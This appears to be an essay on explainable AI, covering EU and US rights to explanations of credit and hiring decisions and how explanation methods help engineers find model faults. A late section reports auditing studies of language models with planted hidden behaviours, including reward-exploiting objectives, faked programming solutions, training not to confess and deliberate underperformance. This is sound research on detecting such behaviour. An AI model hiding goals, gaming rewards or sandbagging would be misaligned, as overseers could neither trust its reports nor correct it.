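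Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, not the reasons for an individual result.

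Credit agencies could also argue that Article 22 did not apply to them, since they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If Article 22 didn't cover the agency in such cases, an applicant might get no useful information from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

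### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the remaining dispute. A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

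An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to receive the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to produce a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation, mainly so that she could express her view and contest the decision. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The agency had to give this explanation even if its system was complex.

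The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require counterfactuals or say which variation a company must report. Ana's bank could therefore mention her debt and leave out her address.

Other parts of the judgment limit this freedom. Ana must be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used, so the bank could not conceal that it used her address. She could also argue that a counterfactual chosen to help her qualify next year does not serve the purpose the Court gave for the right, which is to help her contest this year's refusal. The judgment does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

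Ana's right to check her records is clearer. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data, and Article 16 lets her have errors corrected. Huang and Grote's least demanding proposal, showing people the data used about them, is therefore already law in the EU. Freiesleben and colleagues argue more generally that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to overturn a decision. For example, Ana could submit evidence of her rent payments when she exercises her right to express her view. She less clearly has a right to learn whether other, equally accurate models would have approved her, because Article 15 concerns the decision the bank made.

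Article 22(4) also matters for discrimination claims. It bars automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Proof that a bank's model used Ana's ethnicity would therefore be strong evidence of a breach. Using her address is less clearly a breach, because an address is not itself in a special category.

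### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected its method, and Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal such secrets. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the applicant may see.

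This also partly solves the problem of false explanations. CK could not tell from a letter whether the agency had described its real procedure, and comparing her score with other people's would have exposed their data. A court can inspect both the procedure and the other people's data. But someone has to bring a case first, and litigation can take years. CK's dispute had already produced an enforceable court decision in 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment.

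### Consumer credit since November 2026

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants more specific rights. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

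The word "involves" matters because, under the GDPR, a bank might argue that a loan officer made the final decision and that the model's score was only one consideration. Górski points out that under the directive, Ana has a right to an explanation even if the officer gave the score little weight.

Article 18(3) may help her more than the explanation. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. Income and debt clearly qualify, but the bank would have to argue that living in a particular district is an economic circumstance. If that argument fails, the bank isn't allowed to use district, and the counterfactual "at a different address, you would have been approved" becomes evidence that it broke a rule.

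### When does Article 86 of the AI Act apply?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to information about certain decisions, which Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes as the Act's only right for affected persons. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, but Article 86 excludes those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

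Such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a recruiter rejects Kenji after reading a model's ranking, the employer would have to explain both what the ranking contributed and why he was rejected.

Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the right does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers explanations there. This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan like Ana's but less so for a mortgage, which the directive does not cover, although the GDPR may still apply.

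Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but on the most natural reading it will have little practical effect until December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone Article 86 but did postpone the first three sections of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements such systems must meet. Article 86 depends on that classification, and the sections will not apply to systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027.

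Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that installs a ranking system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duty to explain. Organisations have until August 2030 to bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance.

Two other changes concern discrimination. A new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the safeguards, which include pseudonymising the data, not passing them on and deleting them after use. The article gives a bank a legal basis for holding the protected data it needs to test for discrimination, but does not require the bank to run that test on systems that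 are not high-risk. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the Act, which may help where a pattern of discrimination is visible only across many applicants.

### Principal reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

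According to a 1976 Senate report, this duty was meant to discourage discrimination, show applicants where their credit was deficient and give them a chance to correct a lender's mistaken information. One short notice therefore has to serve both recourse and contestation.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving applicants more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. But they may not omit a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A US lender that used Ana's formula could not leave district out of the notice just because she cannot move.

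Deciding which reasons are principal is difficult. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the points an applicant received on each factor with an average, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The first uses the average for all applicants, and the second uses the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that people who only just qualify at Ana's bank have, on average, an income of 30, a debt of 4 and a district value of 0.2.

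| | Income | Debt | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| Average points, all applicants | 40 | −10 | −2 |
| Ana's shortfall | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Average points, applicants who only just qualify | 30 | −8 | −2 |
| Ana's shortfall | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The reasons are income and district under the first method, and district and debt under the second. Both describe the same refusal accurately, but income, the main reason under the first method, is not among the reasons the bank gives under the second.

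Lenders with more complex models can extend this approach with SHAP. They compute an attribution for each feature, rank the features that lowered the score, and translate the top ones into standard phrases. For Ana's linear formula, the first row of shortfalls is her SHAP values with the sign reversed. The second row is the same calculation with people who barely qualified as the comparison group, so it explains the ten points she was missing rather than her distance from the average applicant. Neither row guarantees that she could get the loan by changing a listed feature. Cheon and colleagues showed this limitation of feature attributions with their responsiveness scores.

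In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that their model is too opaque to explain. It warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that lenders cannot simply tick the nearest entry on the regulator's sample form if that entry does not reflect the actual reason. Circulars are guidance and can be withdrawn, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

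### Duties to people other than the applicant

The AI Act also requires information for the people who build, use and supervise high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make a system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 11 requires technical documentation. All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act.

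*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies these duties to software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Hospital coordinators use the predictions to decide whom to move when beds run out. The researchers found that the Act mostly regulates relations between the provider and the deployer, and contains little about the needs of the clinicians who read the predictions. It also sets no concrete technical requirements for explanations, so a developer has to work out what a coordinator needs to know.

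| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Recipient | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | The procedure and principles actually applied, and a way to contest the decision | Person subject to an automated decision | Contestation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation of the assessment, and a review on request | Consumer applying for credit | Contestation |
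| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected by a high-risk system | Contestation |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for interpreting and overseeing the system | Deployer and its staff | Understanding |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Technical documentation | Authorities | Understanding |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Refused applicant | Recourse and contestation |

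No rule in the table requires advice that the applicant can act on. The US notice may help with recourse, but a lender complies even if every reason on it is something the applicant cannot change.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

None of these laws specifies an explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to match methods to legal duties. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and decided which properties each article demands. They interpret Article 86 as requiring an explanation that includes all the features that mattered and no others, and that is stable and short. They treat resistance to manipulation as a partial requirement, with half the usual weight.

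The score for a method $a$ in one category of properties is a weighted average:

$$w(a)=\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_s\lambda_s}$$

Here $s$ ranges over the properties in the category, $\lambda_s$ is the legal weight, and the scores are rescaled so that 5 becomes 1. The total is the mean of the three category scores. The table shows the results for Article 86. The figures for DiCE (a counterfactual method) and LIME are calculated from the published property scores.

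| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead over DiCE depends on stability, where SHAP scores 4 and DiCE gets the lowest possible score because its random search can return different counterfactuals each time. If a counterfactual method with a more predictable search also scored 4 for stability and matched DiCE on everything else, its total would equal SHAP's 0.80.

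Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. They did not similarly vary the property scores, which are less certain. ChatGPT produced the first estimates of these scores, and the researchers revised all of them using the literature. They say the totals indicate which methods are promising but do not prove compliance.

The larger problem is that the scoring ignores the purpose of the right. Sovrano and colleagues describe Article 86 as enabling people to contest decisions, yet none of the scored properties measures whether an explanation helps anyone do so. SHAP gets the maximum score for faithfulness, but it gives Ana's debt a value of zero, which would give her no hint that the bank's record of that debt was wrong. The CJEU's remark about variations in the data points towards counterfactuals instead, at least under the GDPR.

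### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong kind to give consumers. He compares a model with a judge. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe the judge's moods or the firing of neurons. Similarly, a judge who relies on an expert has to do more than report the expert's conclusion, and a bank should have to do more than report a credit agency's score.

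On this view, the bank would have to tell Ana which data it used, why they were relevant and how they led to a refusal under the law and its own lending rules. It would also have to defend its use of her address.

Górski supports this partly with studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were looking at highlighted passages of text, so the studies are only indirect evidence about loan applicants. His analogy with judges also reveals a risk. A judge's published reasons may differ from what actually decided the case, and a bank could likewise write a respectable justification based on Ana's debt when her address had made the difference. The CJEU rules this out by requiring an explanation of the principles actually applied. A justification must therefore be based on a faithful explanation, even if the applicant never sees a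 SHAP value.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) doubt that after-the-fact methods can provide that foundation. In most situations where the law requires an explanation, the company giving it and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The company also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision. For a complex model, there is usually no agreed correct explanation to check them against.

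The two lists of principal reasons for Ana show how little manipulation this takes. The bank only has to pick the comparison group that puts the less embarrassing reason first. If there are more features than four reasons can cover, the bank might be able to leave an awkward reason off the list.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such methods are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims, and that lawmakers should say more clearly what they want explanations to achieve. An authority with access to the model could test it directly. Their argument is weaker for counterfactuals that the applicant chooses, because the bank then has less control over the question. It does not apply to a copy of Ana's data, which she can check against her own papers.

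### Should individuals have a right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether the law should give individuals this right. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need it for what she calls informed self-advocacy. Institutions make important decisions about people, who need to know the rules so they can plan ahead and object when an institution treats them wrongly. Ana can't plan or object in this way if the bank tells her only that she scored 10.

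Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, replies that the explanations we have moral reasons to want may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. In *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They distinguish several versions of this right and find the popular ones inadequate, in some cases because nobody could provide the explanation. Grote and Paulo favour independent testing of the systems.

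These objections are strongest against a demand to know how a large model really works. They are weaker against a demand for the more modest information described in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, such as which data the agency used and what difference a change in the data would have made. A company can usually find out that difference by running its model again with the changed data.

Outcome tests could show that the bank refuses too many creditworthy people from Ana's district, but not that it has the wrong debt on file for her.

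## Which explanations help developers find and fix faults?

Unlike Ana, an engineer investigating the district penalty at her bank can read the formula, search the loan records behind it, and run the model on as many invented applicants as necessary. Trade secrecy doesn't restrict the engineer's access, and the bank has no reason to mislead its own staff. But Ana at least knows that something went against her, whereas a faulty model can pass every routine test without anyone suspecting it.

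To help with debugging, an explanation has to be faithful to the model being repaired and look different when the fault is present. It also has to cover many cases, since a fault may affect only a few of them. Liao and colleagues mention that debugging tools often combine detailed explanations of single cases with explanations of the whole model. The explanation also has to lead to something the engineer can change, such as a batch of records or a line of code. Ana's SHAP value of −8 for district is faithful, but it doesn't show whether the penalty comes from real defaults, miscoded records or a programming error.

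### Where faults come from

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs at the time of use. The table applies this scheme to the bank. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no real connection to that outcome.

| Origin | Example at the bank | What could expose it |
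|---|---|---|
| Training data: spurious signal | Most old loans from the district date from a recession | An attribution or a global surrogate, if someone doubts the role of the address |
| Training data: wrong labels | A clerk recorded one branch's repaid loans as defaults | Tracing outputs back to training records |
| Training process | A software error resets some of the weights | A fall in accuracy, or an attribution that depends on the weights |
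| Inputs at use | A web form sends income in euros instead of thousands | A check on the range of each input |

With the faulty form, Ana's income would enter the formula as 30,000, her score would be 29,980, and the bank would approve her. Her SHAP value for income would be 29,960, which is large enough for an engineer to notice. But a rule that rejects incomes above 1,000 would catch the error earlier and without an explanation.

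### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success of explanations in debugging concerns a spurious signal. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well in the test pictures. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards through its layers until each pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$, with

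$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

Colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heatmap. For the neural network, the heatmap covered the horse and rider. For the older model, it was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

The researchers checked this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model classified the car as a horse.

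Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for a whole category and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few from each group. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking heatmaps by hand. The software pads pictures at the edges to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding.

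A newer experiment casts doubt on what the heatmaps themselves contributed. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the data. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information. The third had no watermarks. They then added watermarks to test pictures and applied five heatmap methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study.

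All five methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance that the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The methods seem to respond mainly to sharp, bright shapes. The conclusion about the horse tag still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed what the heatmap suggested by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

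### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

A heatmap (also called a saliency map) that does not depend on the model cannot help anyone repair it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network. It memorised over 95 per cent of the random labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

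Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a related method. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model.

Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each gradient by the input value. After the weights were randomized, its heatmaps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, but the signs of the values no longer matched the originals. The bank's formula shows how this can happen. Multiplying Ana's values by the weights gives 30 for income, −10 for debt and −10 for district. If a software error swapped the weights for income and debt, the products would be −60, 5 and −10. Income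 would still have the largest product in absolute value because its input, 30, is large, so an engineer who looked only at sizes would miss the error.

The results of these tests also depend on the pictures used. In a picture with a single object, a heatmap has little else to highlight, whatever the model has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the model's weights without revealing the fault an engineer is looking for.

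### Which planted faults do attributions reveal?

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults and tested 15 attribution methods on them, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They created a spurious signal by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds and could tell empty skies from empty forests 97 per cent of the time. Most heatmaps showed this reliance. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the background, and the other two scored below 0.1.

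The methods did worse with wrong labels. The researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with the one it would have had under the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps gave almost no sign of the error. They were also poor at revealing unsuitable inputs, because heatmaps for pictures of clothing often looked much the same whether the network was trained on clothing or handwritten digits.

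The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3. For a model with wrong training labels they were 1, 2 and 1, but participants said they had rejected it because of its predictions, not its heatmaps. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can easily see when a predicted breed is wrong, and may use heatmaps more on unfamiliar tasks.

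### Faults that nobody suspects

The pictures in those tests contained the planted signal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the engineer does not know what to look for. In one task, a network estimated age groups from hand X-rays. The researchers gave every training X-ray of a child before puberty a hospital tag or, in other versions, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85 per cent of other pictures into that group, and as normal if it moved less than 10 per cent. The table gives the range of similarity scores for four heatmap methods when the signal was the tag.

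| Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on pictures with the tag, and an ideal heatmap of the tag alone | The method can confirm a suspected tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Faulty and normal models on pictures without the tag | The method gives no warning of an unknown tag | 0.35–0.75 |
| Faulty and normal models on pictures with the tag | The method raises false alarms | 0.51–0.68 |

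Someone who already suspected a visible signal could use the methods to confirm it, but the methods also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. None reliably revealed the blur. The middle row is less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion suggests. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 there, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the faulty model's heatmaps did look different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, and concludes that some methods may detect unknown signals. But an engineer usually has only one model, and an odd heatmap for a hand image without a tag does not suggest that a tag is the problem.

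In an accompanying experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model, some after a warning about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation, so none of the explanations led people to reject these models. With the warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Only about half the participants had ever trained a model, so experts might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which three kinds of heatmap helped people predict a biased model's decisions, while a control heatmap unrelated to the model did not.

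A fault is easier to find when an engineer already suspects it, because she can test for it directly. Suppose the bank's software wrongly subtracts 50 points from any application without a phone number, and one application in a hundred has none. An engineer who suspects this can delete the phone number from an application and see the score fall. If she had no suspicion and read explanations for 20 random applications, there would be an 82 per cent chance that all of them included a phone number. Even a correct explanation of Ana's refusal would not reveal the fault, because Ana gave her number.

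The engineer also has to recognise that the model's behaviour is a fault, which is easier when the model relies on a tag on an X-ray than when it penalises someone for their address. A heatmap can show only which parts of an image matter. If it highlights a blurred background, the engineer can't tell from it whether the blur, the colour or an object there matters.

### What data scientists do with explanation tools

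Professionals have trouble with these tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model of people's incomes, after planting common problems in the data. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which serves as its own explanation. One problem was the false cluster of high earners aged 38 that Chen and colleagues later used in their simulations. Only 4 of the 11 noticed it, and one noticed that three names for government employees referred to the same group.

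On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away what they saw. One participant compared averages, got the same odd result for age as SHAP had, and concluded, "All's good!" Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants considered the model ready to deploy. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less effort. Kaur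 (2024) cites several studies that found similar misuse and over-trust among both practitioners and lay users.

### Searching the errors and the training data

A global surrogate covers all cases at once but can miss rare faults. If the missing phone number affects one application in a hundred, a decision tree that leaves it out loses at most one percentage point of agreement with the model. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that global methods often miss infrequent shortcuts, and that explanations of single cases may not reveal a shortcut every time the model uses it.

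Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes instead. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases with many errors, and a person describes what the cases in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two such algorithms with 15 people and a model that detects objects in photographs. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses, such as that the model fails to detect an object in a certain setting. The researchers then found new pictures that matched each description and calculated

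$$\mathrm{Gap}=\text{accuracy on the whole class}-\text{accuracy on the described group}$$

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold. People formed correct hypotheses more often from the algorithms' groups than from random samples of errors. But different people described the same group differently, and hypotheses that matched more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct.

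Suppose 18 of 20 wrongly refused loan applicants rent their homes. This suggests that the model misjudges renters only if renters make up a smaller share of all applicants. If 90 per cent of all applicants rent, 18 out of 20 is what one would expect by chance. The engineer therefore has to check the applicants whom the model judged correctly as well. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) combines this approach with heatmaps, grouping pictures by the shortcuts that contributed to the output. Some small groups contained a large share of all test errors.

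Training-data attribution traces an output to the examples that shaped it. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test case can be defined as

$$I(z)=L(x_{\text{test}};\hat\theta_{-z})-L(x_{\text{test}};\hat\theta)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on the test case, $\hat\theta$ are its parameters, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters it would have if training had left out $z$. Since retraining for every example would take too long, influence functions estimate the difference. This suits the clerk's mistake better than any attribution to features. Suppose the bank's data include 100 loans from the district with 40 recorded defaults, 30 of them miscoded. SHAP can show only that district lowers Ana's score, while a ranking of influential records could lead the engineer to the 30 wrong entries.

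Evidence that ranking training examples helps developers find faults is limited. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, pictures with the planted signal were more common among the top-ranked training pictures when the model was faulty. But this happened only when the test picture also contained the signal, so the engineer again had to know what to look for. Participants who received these rankings did not reject the faulty models, even after a warning.

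### Looking for planted faults in language models

For text, too, attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same input. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that how well they find shortcuts depends on the type of shortcut and the methods' settings. It instead looks for shortcuts in the model's internal components. Developers of large language models have tested such methods in auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system.

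Such games are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received milder or stricter training not to confess.

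The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if one of them was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
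| Letting the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five tools that do helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training. For these, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference for models that had the same training but had learned from conversations. With the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points, both for models that had learned from documents and for those that had learned from conversations.

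Internal tools did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Guo and colleagues used to audit for toxic training data, found active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 8 runs with these hints, and in 15 runs with each of two tools that used a helper model.

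The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, may make better use of such evidence. They also cite earlier work in which auditors without access to models' internals failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests, so questioning a model is not always enough.

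Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples leaves distinct traces inside a model, which could make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools with the same kind of game, says it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

### From diagnosis to repair

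Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five ways of repairing image classifiers that rely on a spurious signal. To make the task hard, they used few training pictures, with hardly any showing the signal without the category or the category without the signal. The three methods that use explanations generally improved performance on new data more than the other two. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates pictures that differ just enough to reverse the model's decision and adds them to the training data.

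The bank's engineer could do something similar by adding, for every past loan, a copy with the other district value and the same repayment result. District then does not help predict repayment, so a linear formula fitted to the enlarged data gives it a weight of zero. This repair works well if the old records were misleading. If people in the district do default more often, for reasons that income and debt do not capture, the new formula will be less accurate. Whether the bank may use addresses at all is a separate question.

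Four of the five methods require someone to record which training pictures contain the signal. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this with SpRAy, but it worked poorly with complex signals and very small groups. The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to choose a method's settings, because only a handful of pictures could be used to judge which version was best.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) collects other cases where an explanation led to a fix. In one, a model identified medical concepts in a knee X-ray and then used them to grade arthritis. When experts corrected the concepts, the grades improved significantly. But specialists have to define the concepts for each task, and each correction fixes one prediction without changing the model. In another, developers adjusted a language model's internal features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns,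 and the model did better on coding tasks that needed them.

These results are closer to what developers need than a test of whether someone can name the fault. For the toxic-data audit, Hullman similarly suggests measuring whether a fix based on the explanation reduces toxic output on new prompts.

Developers can often find faults without explanations by studying a model's errors. The quality testers in the dog-breed experiment rejected most faulty models because of their predictions. In the watermark experiment, testing the models on different data revealed the shortcut more clearly than any heatmap did. Clark and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For models that had learned to use the watermark, this rate fell from 92 to 79 per cent when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs in the test pictures.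 For models trained on balanced data, it stayed at 89 per cent whether or not the watermark was more common on dogs in the test pictures.

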